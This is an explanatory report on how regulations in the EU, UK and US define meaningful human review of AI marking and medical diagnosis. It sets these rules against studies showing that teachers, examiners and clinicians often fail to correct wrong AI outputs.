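Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

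The Act does not generally require a person to check every output. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, so the double reading of mammograms comes from screening practice, not from the Act. A university that monitored average marks and read a sample of essays might satisfy Article 14, depending on the risks, while failing the ICO's test for every essay that nobody read.

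A rule that reviewers be aware of automation bias does not require them to resist it. Given Green's evidence on the limits of training, an institution could train its staff conscientiously, as the Act requires, and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

The ICO's draft and the AI Act can both be compared with the six conditions for an active review.

| What a reviewer needs | ICO's draft criteria | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
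|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The data and factors behind the decision | Means to interpret the output correctly |
| Understanding of the system's limits | Yes | Yes |
| Power to change the result | Yes, before it takes effect | Yes, including a way to stop the system |
| Time | No mention | No mention, unless "support" includes it |
| Competence | Suitable training and qualifications | Necessary competence and training |
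| Motive | No mention | No mention beyond awareness of automation bias |

The most serious gap is probably the lack of any standard for how much time a reviewer needs. The ICO's criteria imply some minimum, since a reviewer can't take the relevant data into account without enough time to read it, but neither text gives an institution a way to work out that minimum.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

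Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses of AI in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes includes AI marking, even when the results are used only to steer a student's learning, so formative use is not automatically exempt.

The high-risk rules exempt systems that do not materially influence a decision, provided that they don't profile people. The Act's introductory text gives the example of one that compares a teacher's marks with that teacher's usual pattern and flags inconsistencies afterwards. A university might therefore be exempt if it uses AI only to check its lecturers' marks, but not if it uses the same model to propose marks.

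Medical AI mostly falls under a different rule in the Act. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an independent body to assess the device before it goes on sale. This covers most software that helps diagnose patients. Annex III also lists systems that triage emergency patients.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A teaching hospital could therefore have to comply in 2027 for a system that grades its medical students' consultations, but not until 2028 for one that reads its patients' scans. The duties for medical devices may also change before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission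 proposed moving these devices to a part of the Act in which Articles 14 and 26 would not apply directly.

### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

Exam boards and other awarding organisations in England may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual confirmed this when it wrote to them in September 2023. Its reasons are that its rules require a human judgement in marking decisions, and that it fears bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make results unfair (Ofqual, 2024).

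Ofqual's rules define an assessor as a person who marks work or checks someone else's marking, and who judges what level a learner has reached. In its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications explains that AI therefore can't be an assessor on its own. The notice applies this rule to both external exams and work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

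Ofqual does not treat simple automated marking as AI if the computer only applies marking rules set by human experts and cannot adapt beyond them. An engine that gives a point for the word "oxygen" would be an example. Similarly, the ICO does not consider a system to be making its own decision when it applies a rule someone has already set.

Ofqual published a revised version of Ofqual (2024) on 16 July 2026, with more emphasis on innovation and growth. The regulator said in a notice that its approach "remains the same". BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reproduced the notice in its post *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

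The rules clearly forbid AI from marking alone, but what the human has to add is much less clear. Ofqual's usual wording rules out AI as the "sole" marker, and *Using AI in marking* (Ofqual, 2026) repeats it. In one passage, however, Williamson writes that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would break the rules. If only sole marking is prohibited, an examiner might be able to do no more than approve the AI's marks, but if primary marking is prohibited too, the AI can only support or check an examiner who marks the work first. Williamson also calls what kind of human involvement would be enough, and how much, "a key regulatory question", so Ofqual had not settled the matter in January 2026.

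Ofqual does not regulate university degrees. Universities rely instead on the principle that outsiders should not second-guess academic judgement. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this principle protects a mark only if an expert formed a view of the work, and that whether an expert did so is a question of fact.

### US state laws on clinicians

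Some American states have passed laws specifically about clinicians and AI. These laws regulate different decisions, so one state's law is a poor guide to what another state requires.

California's SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, governs how health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. An AI system may not deny, delay or modify care on these grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can make the determination, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The statute is unusually specific about the evidence a reviewer must consider, so reading only the AI system's recommendation does not satisfy it. It does not regulate how a hospital doctor uses AI to reach a diagnosis.

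Texas's SB 1188, which took effect on 1 September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI. The review must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and practitioners must tell patients that they use AI. The law does not expressly require them to review the evidence behind the record, so a doctor might correct every sentence of an AI-drafted report without opening the scan.

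An Illinois therapy law passed in August 2025 prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently, or generate treatment plans without the professional's review and approval. The law doesn't specify what the professional must examine before approving a plan.

### The rules applied to one exam mark

Suppose an AI system gives an A-level history essay 17 marks out of 25. An experienced examiner spends 20 seconds looking at the mark and the AI's comments, then clicks "approve". The essay deserved 21, and the student misses out on a university place because of the lost marks.

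The exam board has complied with the narrowest reading of Ofqual's rule, because a person approved the mark. But an assessor is someone who judges the student's attainment, and Ofqual could reasonably say that only the AI did that, because 20 seconds isn't enough to read the essay. Ofqual hasn't specified whether the examiner must read the whole answer, form an independent judgement, or just look for obvious mistakes.

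Under the UK GDPR, the next question is whether the decision is significant. The ICO lists awarding grades among the decisions that may be significant. One mark on one question may not be, but a grade that loses someone a university place probably is. The examiner had the training and authority to change the mark, but she did not take the essay into account, so the ICO would probably regard her approval as a rubber stamp. This would not in itself make the decision unlawful, but the exam board would have to provide the safeguards for automated decisions, including a way to obtain human intervention. The draft guidance does not specify how much of an essay a reviewer must read, or whether a quick look is enough when the AI system is very accurate.

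If the exam took place in an EU country after 2 December 2027, the AI Act would also apply. The developer would have to make the system's limits clear, and the exam board would have to choose a competent examiner and support her. The board might argue that it had done both. "Necessary support" could well include time to read, but the Act doesn't specify how much, so institutions will have to wait for standards, guidance or court cases to settle it.

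None of these rules sets a minimum share of AI errors that a reviewer must catch. An examiner who read the essay carefully and still agreed with the AI's incorrect mark of 17 would probably have satisfied all of them. The 20-second approval would raise the same legal questions even if the AI's mark had been correct.

### The rules applied to one AI-read scan

Suppose an AI tool misses a thin bleed close to the skull on a patient's head scan and drafts a report describing the scan as normal. An emergency doctor reads the report, glances at two of the images and sends the patient home.

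In Britain, rubber-stamping could have more serious legal consequences for the scan than for the exam, because the scan is health data. If a decision based on health data is solely automated, safeguards alone do not make it lawful. The hospital would also need either the patient's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. A doctor who fails to look at the scan properly could therefore make the decision solely automated, and unlawful if the hospital lacks those grounds.

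Whether a person was meaningfully involved depends on which decision counts. The doctor may have barely looked at the images but carefully examined the patient and asked about symptoms before sending them home. In that case a person was meaningfully involved in the discharge, but perhaps not in the finding that there was no bleed. The ICO's definition of a decision is broad enough to include a conclusion that influences later action. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling raises the same issue, because it matters whether the discharge drew "strongly" on the AI finding. Neither source explains when a finding counts as a decision in its own right in medicine, where one finding is often part of a larger judgement.

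The AI Act would require an EU hospital, from August 2028 at the earliest, to assign oversight of the tool to someone with the necessary competence. An emergency doctor is qualified to treat the patient but may rarely interpret head scans. The Act doesn't specify whether the hospital needs a radiologist or whether a doctor with some training in the tool is enough.

Texas law would require the doctor to review the AI-generated record, which the doctor did, and to tell the patient about the AI. The statute does not specify which images a doctor must open, so whether checking two images and a draft report is a proper review depends on the Medical Board's record standards. California's SB 1120 would apply only if an insurer later used AI to refuse the patient a follow-up scan.

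The rules differ further when no clinician looks at the scan. In the breast screening simulation by Dahlblom and colleagues, mammograms with a low AI score counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. If a British screening programme adopted that design, monitoring interval cancers would not count as meaningful involvement in any one woman's result under the ICO's draft. If a normal result counts as a significant decision, the programme would need to meet one of the conditions for using health data in automated decisions. Under the EU AI Act, statistical monitoring might count as oversight of the same system, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each woman's result.

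## Do teachers and examiners correct wrong AI marks?

Researchers and exam authorities have begun to record what reviewers do with AI marks. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Greece in which every teacher received a mark that the researchers knew was wrong.

### A wrong mark with the answers beside it

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, recruited 1,339 serving teachers for a short online survey. Each teacher saw one exercise from their own subject, with a student's five answers, a list of which were right and which were wrong, and an existing mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers, chosen at random, read that the mark came from a colleague, and the rest read that it came from an AI grading system.

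The researchers also randomised whether the 5 was too harsh or too lenient. In one version, four of the five answers were right, so the work deserved 8. In the other, only one was right, so it deserved 2. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct mark, so leaving the 5 unchanged gave a gap of 3 points.

| Version | Correct mark | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
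|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh 5/10 | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient 5/10 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the correct one if they thought an AI system had given it than if they thought a colleague had. The adjusted difference is 0.300 points, or 22% of the gap between teachers' marks and the correct mark under the colleague label. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%, and the rest comes from adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and similar characteristics. Such adjustment is normal in a randomised experiment and usually makes the estimate more precise. But here it raised the estimate by half, so it is better to conclude that teachers did somewhat worse under the AI label than that they did exactly 22% worse.

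The AI label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis of both versions together gives better evidence that direction matters, because the AI label widened the gap significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

Teachers missed much of the error regardless of the label, which is a bigger problem than the label's effect. About half of the three-point error remained in the harsh version and about 60% in the lenient one, even though the information needed to correct it was on the screen. Some of this is probably anchoring on the suggested mark of 5. Some may be ordinary marking habits, since a teacher may dislike giving any child 2 out of 10. The experiment can't separate the two because no group marked the work without first seeing a suggested mark.

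It also can't be used to calculate the two basic measures of review. The catch rate is unknown because an average gap of 1.5 could mean that half the teachers corrected the mark fully and half left it alone, or that everyone moved halfway. The false override rate is unknown because every suggested mark was wrong, so the teachers had no chance to wrongly change a correct one.

The models in the OpRaise project took several points off the best essays. If AI systems tend to mark good work harshly, a teacher who defers to them would let down the strongest students most. Other systems may mark too generously. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a study in which AI tools gave higher marks than human markers on average. An institution therefore needs to know whether its own system errs towards harshness or generosity before it can tell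 which students a deferential reviewer will harm.

### Which teachers deferred, and why

The extra deference to harsh AI marks was concentrated among teachers a school might well choose to run an AI marking system. The label effect was 0.463 points for teachers under 51, 0.442 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, and 0.486 for those who rated their own technological skills highly. It was 0.533 for humanities teachers. The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology.

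These results undermine the assumption that the most technically confident teachers will be the best at catching an AI system's mistakes, but a school shouldn't rearrange its staff because of them. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues warn that the intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age.

The reason for the deference is less clear. After entering their mark, teachers rated the initial grader's ability, fairness, sense of responsibility and other qualities. Goulas and colleagues estimate that perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label effect for harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate parts of the effect. Because the ratings came after the marking decision, the decision could also explain the ratings.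 A teacher who has just left a 5 in place has a reason to rate whoever gave it as competent. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

On average, teachers rated the AI system as less able than the colleague, in both the harsh and lenient versions. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation that the AI label made the grader seem more able, which led teachers to leave the harsh mark alone. The label effect may be real but have a different cause.

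The teachers were somewhat sceptical of AI marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. In their comments, many worried that an AI system would have no information about a pupil's illness or difficult home life. A school can't rely on this general scepticism to make its staff correct particular marks.

The experiment also differed from marking in a working school. It used one exercise per teacher, no real student's grade was at stake, and the median participant finished the whole survey in about seven minutes. The answer list made the task easier than real marking, where a teacher must first work out what is wrong with the answer, which suggests that real reviewers would miss more. But a teacher who reads an essay closely may form a firmer view than one who glances at a list, and Goulas and colleagues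 accept that real conditions could increase or reduce deference. Participants were also older and more highly qualified than Greek teachers in general.

Two registered follow-up trials could fill some of these gaps. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes the first, in which a planned 1,500 teachers would mark short pieces of work with no AI suggestion, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade and a brief rationale. Some of the suggested grades would be right and others wrong. This design includes the missing comparison group and would let the researchers estimate how often teachers reject wrong grades and how often they reject right ones.

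The second trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), was registered with a target of 3,000 teachers and uses a real handwritten script. The researchers vary the student's name and whether the teacher has no AI help, an ordinary chatbot, or an assistant they designed to be either fair or harsh. The two trials were due to end in January and July 2026, but neither appears to have published results by early December.

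### Teaching assistants and AI feedback

Teaching assistants using FeedbackWriter changed its AI judgements thousands of times. Lu, Ju and colleagues built the system for an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan (*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, 2026). It divides the mark scheme into about 35 small requirements per essay, such as explaining that both consumers and producers bear the burden of a tax. For each requirement, OpenAI's GPT-4o model highlights the relevant sentences, judges whether the student has met it and drafts a comment. The teaching assistant can reverse the judgement with one click. The box for feedback to the student starts empty, so students see AI text only if the teaching assistant adds it.

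The trial ran in early 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The researchers randomly assigned the assistants and their class sections to either FeedbackWriter or the same interface without AI suggestions, then swapped the groups for the second assignment. Students wrote a draft, received comments and revised it.

The assistants reviewed 703 essays with AI, keeping 88.7% of the system's judgements and reversing 11.3% (2,747). They wrote 6,121 comments, of which 51.3% began as AI suggestions and about 22% as stock comments from earlier semesters. In 806 cases, they edited an AI suggestion or stock comment after inserting it. Some edits shortened a comment or pointed to a particular passage, while others added a judgement missing from the AI draft. When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, for example, assistants sometimes replaced several narrow AI comments with one that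 explained the underlying problem.

The assistants were far from rubber-stamping the AI's judgements, but their override rate of 11.3% doesn't show how many wrong judgements they missed. Another part of the study allows a rough estimate. The researchers scored the essays with the same model and method that FeedbackWriter uses, then tested that scoring by having an expert judge 60 randomly chosen essays by hand. The expert disagreed with 15.4% of the AI judgements. If FeedbackWriter's suggestions were also wrong 15.4% of the time, the assistants caught at most about 73% of the errors, and fewer if any of their reversals were mistakes. The true figure could be well above or below this, because the expert and the assistants looked at different essays and may have read the mark scheme differently.

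Assistants reversed about 4.7 judgements per first draft on the first assignment but only 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second assignment's mark scheme, which set out the requirements more explicitly and so was easier for the model to apply. That is plausible, but the groups had swapped by then, so a different set of assistants was using the AI system, and they may have been readier to accept its judgements. Separate accuracy figures for the two assignments would help to distinguish these explanations.

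In interviews, the assistants said that the AI system tended to be too strict and that they preferred this. A false "missing" sent them back to the essay, where they could find the sentence that met the requirement, whereas a false "met" gave them no reason to look. In the Greek experiment, however, teachers were more inclined to leave AI marks unchanged when the marks were harsh. One difference is that the assistants were checking narrow claims against highlighted sentences, while the Greek teachers were reconsidering an overall mark. But the Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, which should have made their check even easier. The assistants' view also rests on their own accounts, which were wrong about at least the time saved. All of them said the suggestions saved time, but the system's logs showed that they spent about as long on each essay as they did without AI.

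Students who received the AI-assisted comments improved their drafts more. Their average score rose from 47% to 69%, compared with 50% to 67% for the other students. After statistical adjustment, the benefit was about 5 percentage points, or roughly two extra requirements met (reported effect size 0.50). However, the score came from the same AI method that had prompted the comments. If the model consistently misreads a requirement, a student who follows its advice will gain the point whether or not the draft meets the actual requirement. On a later test, marked by staff who didn't know which comments each student had received, the two groups did about equally well.

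The assistants also scored more consistently when they used the AI system. Its suggestions may have helped them apply the mark scheme properly, or may have drawn them towards the same marks even where the model was wrong.

### Classroom teachers and portfolio assessors

The Michigan assistants had all done very well in the course, trained for a semester and attended weekly meetings to agree on standards. Schoolteachers who try an AI grading tool seldom have that much support. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 volunteer teachers in Washington state as they used the Colleague AI platform with their own classes. Students submitted 936 pieces of work, and the system graded a median of about 92% of the work submitted for each assessment.

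Teachers quickly found errors in the scores. One found that the system had marked some students out of 20 on an assessment worth 10 points. Another found that it had deducted points for things that weren't in the mark scheme. Teachers liked the written comments better and often treated them as a first draft. However, in the survey, which only 13 teachers answered, 18% (two or three people) called the feedback incorrect or misleading, and another 24% called it vague or unhelpful.

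These were obvious faults that a teacher can notice without rereading the student's work. Tian and colleagues did not measure how many wrong scores the teachers changed, or how many wrong but plausible ones they left. A score of 6 that should have been 8 looks much less suspicious than a score out of the wrong total. In one English class, students asked their teacher why such positive comments came with such a low score.

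To qualify, trainee teachers in Australia must pass an assessment of their teaching based on a portfolio of lesson plans, pupils' work and reflections. *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant with six experienced assessors at one university. As safeguards, assessors were supposed to form their own judgement before looking at the AI output, the system had to cite an excerpt for each claim, and assessors had to explain any disagreement with the AI.

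Marking one portfolio without AI took an average of 79 minutes. Marking another with AI took about 13, and the fastest assessor took about 8. The assessors said they had saved the time on writing, and their feedback was longer, covered more of the required standards and cited evidence more often. But assessors at this university typically spend three to four hours on a portfolio. Eight minutes seems too short to read one properly, reach an independent judgement, check the AI system's excerpts and edit the feedback. The shorter times are at least as consistent with shallower reading as with greater efficiency.

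The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because the two portfolios were different and everyone marked the one without AI first. The AI system and the assessors disagreed on 15% of the judgements that the researchers compared. The assessors found these disagreements useful because they had to go back to the evidence and explain what they thought was good enough. But the study had no reference standard to show who was right, and Ersozlu and colleagues planted no errors to test whether the assessors would find them. Any cases where the assessor and the AI system agreed on something false are more worrying, and these would be among the other 85%.

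The Michigan and Newcastle results both suggest a trade-off between saving time and correcting errors. Reviewers who made thousands of corrections saved no time. Other reviewers saved five-sixths of their time, but there is no evidence of how many errors they would catch.

### Human scorers in the Texas state tests

Texas avoids asking people to correct a machine's marks. Since December 2023, the state has used an automated engine to score most written answers in its STAAR school tests. The change followed a redesign that added many more written questions. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year. The engine is feature-based, not a general-purpose chatbot, and measures spelling, grammar, organisation and meaning.

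Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state scored 9.69 million answers in its reading and writing tests that spring. The engine scored every answer, and about 28% then went to human scorers as well:

- about 16% because the engine had low confidence in its score
- about 10% at random
- about 2% because the answer or the score looked unusual.

The human scorers do not see the engine's score, so they can't defer to it in the way that the Greek experiment measured. Their score replaces the engine's. The engine influences them mainly because it determines which answers they receive.

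That decision seems to work reasonably well. The engine agreed less often with human scorers on the low-confidence answers, so the flags did pick out harder cases. On the random sample, every question met the agency's standards for agreement. For short answers, for example, the standards required the engine to match human scores almost as often as two humans match each other. The agency also used the random sample to refit the engine during the test period, so human scoring corrected the engine as well as individual results.

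No person read the remaining 72% or so of answers. Good average agreement on the random sample doesn't help a student whose answer the engine misjudged with high confidence. Fixed rules automatically gave some of the unread answers a zero, for example if an essay had fewer than nine words or was mostly copied text. Those two rules alone applied to about 15% of third-grade essays, written mostly by eight- and nine-year-olds.

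A person sees one of these answers only if a parent or school district asks for a rescore. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests and 35% received higher scores. Across Texas, scores had changed on nearly 6,200 (28%) of the roughly 21,600 tests submitted by then. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 scores went up, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it.

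The 28% figure covers only answers from tests that districts chose to submit because the scores looked too low, so it is not the engine's overall error rate. The Texas rule also prevents scores from falling on review. Even two equally careful people would disagree on some essays, and the results would show only the cases where the second scored higher. The agency adds that humans had originally scored some of the rescored answers.

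In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had challenged the scoring. The chief justice wrote that rescoring can show that the engine and a person disagreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". Williamson draws the same distinction between agreement and accuracy for English exams.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Dallas submitted about 450 of these tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale, and two competent scorers would seldom differ by that much. These results are still weak evidence of how common such errors are, because a district that searches thousands of results for implausible ones will find rare cases. But they do show that earlier checks had missed large discrepancies, which were found only when someone who knew the students, or at least their schoolwork,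 thought the scores looked wrong. Districts and families had asked for rescores of fewer than 1% of the more than 3 million reading tests taken that year.

In September 2026 The Texas Tribune reported that scores had changed in 11 Texas districts after content experts rescored short typed answers in an annual review. The agency said its automated engine had scored none of those answers. Unlike the Dallas rescores, this review didn't depend on a school suspecting an error or being willing to risk a fee.

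The state also now has human scorers automatically rescore a student's essay when the student is one point from the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The agency introduced this with the December 2025 high school tests, ahead of a law that requires it from the 2027–28 school year. The rule provides human review where a small error does the most damage, regardless of the engine's confidence in its score. It doesn't cover a student whose essay lost 4 points by mistake if that error left them well short of the next level, so the largest errors may still be corrected only if someone requests a rescore.

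## Do clinicians correct wrong AI findings?

In experiments, clinicians accept many wrong AI findings, much as the Greek teachers only partly corrected wrong marks. Medical researchers have tested more variations than education researchers, comparing right advice with wrong advice, beginners with specialists and, in the more useful studies, clinicians with and without the AI. The last comparison helps show whether wrong advice led to a wrong diagnosis or the doctor would have made it anyway.

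### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

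Radiologists at every level of experience corrected fewer than half of the wrong AI suggestions. The least experienced chose the correct category for about 80% of images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

The radiologists corrected 20% to 46% of the wrong "AI" suggestions and overrode 18% to 20% of the right ones. At those rates, the most experienced radiologists would correct five or six of the 12 wrong suggestions but override about five of the 28 right ones, leaving almost as many errors as with no review. The least experienced would end up with about 15 errors, compared with 12 for the "AI" alone. Some of these errors are minor, since choosing a neighbouring category counts as wrong.

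The experiment did not use an AI system, however; the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. No patient's care depended on the answers either. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic. The radiologists also did not read the images unaided, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misjudged on their own.

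In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. In this study, the AI clearly led readers to miss cancers they would otherwise have found, but the 32-point drop may not apply to ordinary screening because the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

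### What clinicians would have decided alone

Knowing how clinicians perform without AI can change the meaning of a result. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other abnormalities in three X-ray examinations each of the arm or hand. Participants first answered without AI help, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The system the researchers chose had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. It missed one abnormality with a stated confidence of 99.3%.

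Participants' accuracy rose from 49% to 63% when the AI was right and fell from 62% to 58% when it was wrong. They had started out 13 points more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong, but this advantage disappeared once they had seen its diagnosis. Comparing only the final accuracies, 63% and 58%, would therefore understate how much it mattered whether the AI was right.

The fall in accuracy after wrong AI advice was not statistically significant. Conditions were also poor, with over 40% of participants using a mobile phone, which probably helps explain the low accuracy throughout. No participants looked a second time without the AI, so a little of the change in both directions may come from looking again.

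*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. In this simulation, 13 family doctors from Madrid conducted 260 spoken consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with patients played by a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it produced the same kind of suggestions, but the doctors didn't see them and had no reference books or websites. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, as an author affiliation, but the three doctors who judged the diagnoses didn't know which consultations had used the AI, and the researchers published their data.

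With the AI, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% without it. The results for wrong suggestions are more relevant to review:

| | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations with a wrong AI suggestion | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |
| Consultations with a correct AI suggestion | 89 | 73 |
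| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the correct suggestion | 73 (82%) | 47 (64%) |

Doctors who never saw the wrong suggestion made the same mistake 40% of the time (second column), presumably because the same symptoms misled them too, so automation bias can't be blamed for all 29 matches with wrong suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the groups was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so seeing wrong suggestions may have made no difference.

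The published totals also give an estimate of how often doctors diagnosed correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Their first diagnosis was right in at most 6 of 51 such consultations (12%) when they could see the suggestion, and at most 14 of 47 (30%) when it was hidden. These figures come from subtracting the diagnoses that matched a correct suggestion from all correct first diagnoses. The numbers are small and the researchers didn't plan this comparison, but it suggests that seeing the wrong suggestions did some harm.

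The assistant helped most with the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by 44 points. On the easiest quarter, accuracy was about 8 points lower with the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues caution against relying on this pattern, because they defined an "easy" case as one that the unaided doctors had got right. The doctors will have got some of those cases right by luck, so accuracy on them would tend to be lower the next time even without the assistant.

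### Flawed advice from a language model

A language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis, whereas an AI suggestion on a mammogram is just one category on a scale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a summer 2025 experiment on how 44 doctors in Pakistan responded to language model advice. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors, chosen at random.

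Doctors who received only the original AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were correct 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively.

These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation lowered scores. They appear to cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the drop on the other three was about twice the average, or 28 points for reasoning. Consulting the AI was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. Those who didn't could not have followed a flawed recommendation.

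The doctors in the trial did worse with flawed AI advice than with sound advice, so 20 hours of training in critical evaluation was not enough to protect them. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none. As Sánchez notes, it also doesn't show that training is useless, because there were no untrained doctors to compare.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light that rated each recommendation using three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. Doctors can therefore respond to a warning about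 a specific case, which a general training course can't give.

### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

Hospitals might hope to solve the problem by giving the review to senior staff. The most striking support for this comes from the smallest study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In it, 21 clinicians, about half of them still in training, each read four real case records and said whether they would refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software underlined behaviours that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a conclusion.

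Clinicians were right in 62.5% of decisions when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. But the second figure is based on only ten decisions. Fully trained clinicians got four of their six right, and trainees got all four of theirs wrong. Without the software, clinicians were right 66.7% of the time, slightly more often than with correct advice. But the cases differed, so this doesn't mean that correct advice did harm.

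One record included a sentence stating that the child had autism, which the researchers had accidentally left in. The software suggested that the child did not have autism, and only two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion reached the right conclusion, compared with three of the six who read the record without the software. Clinicians were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice, so a hospital couldn't have used their confidence to find the errors.

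The table compares accuracy by experience in the three studies that report it.

| Study and group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: least experienced | Not measured | 80% | 20% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: most experienced | Not measured | 82% | 46% |
| Rainey and colleagues: students | 44% where the AI was right, 59% where it was wrong | 57% | 49% |
| Rainey and colleagues: qualified | 51% where the AI was right, 69% where it was wrong | 65% | 64% |
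| Leroy and colleagues: trainees | 65% | 69% | 0% (0 of 4) |
| Leroy and colleagues: fully trained | 68% | 56% | 67% (4 of 6) |

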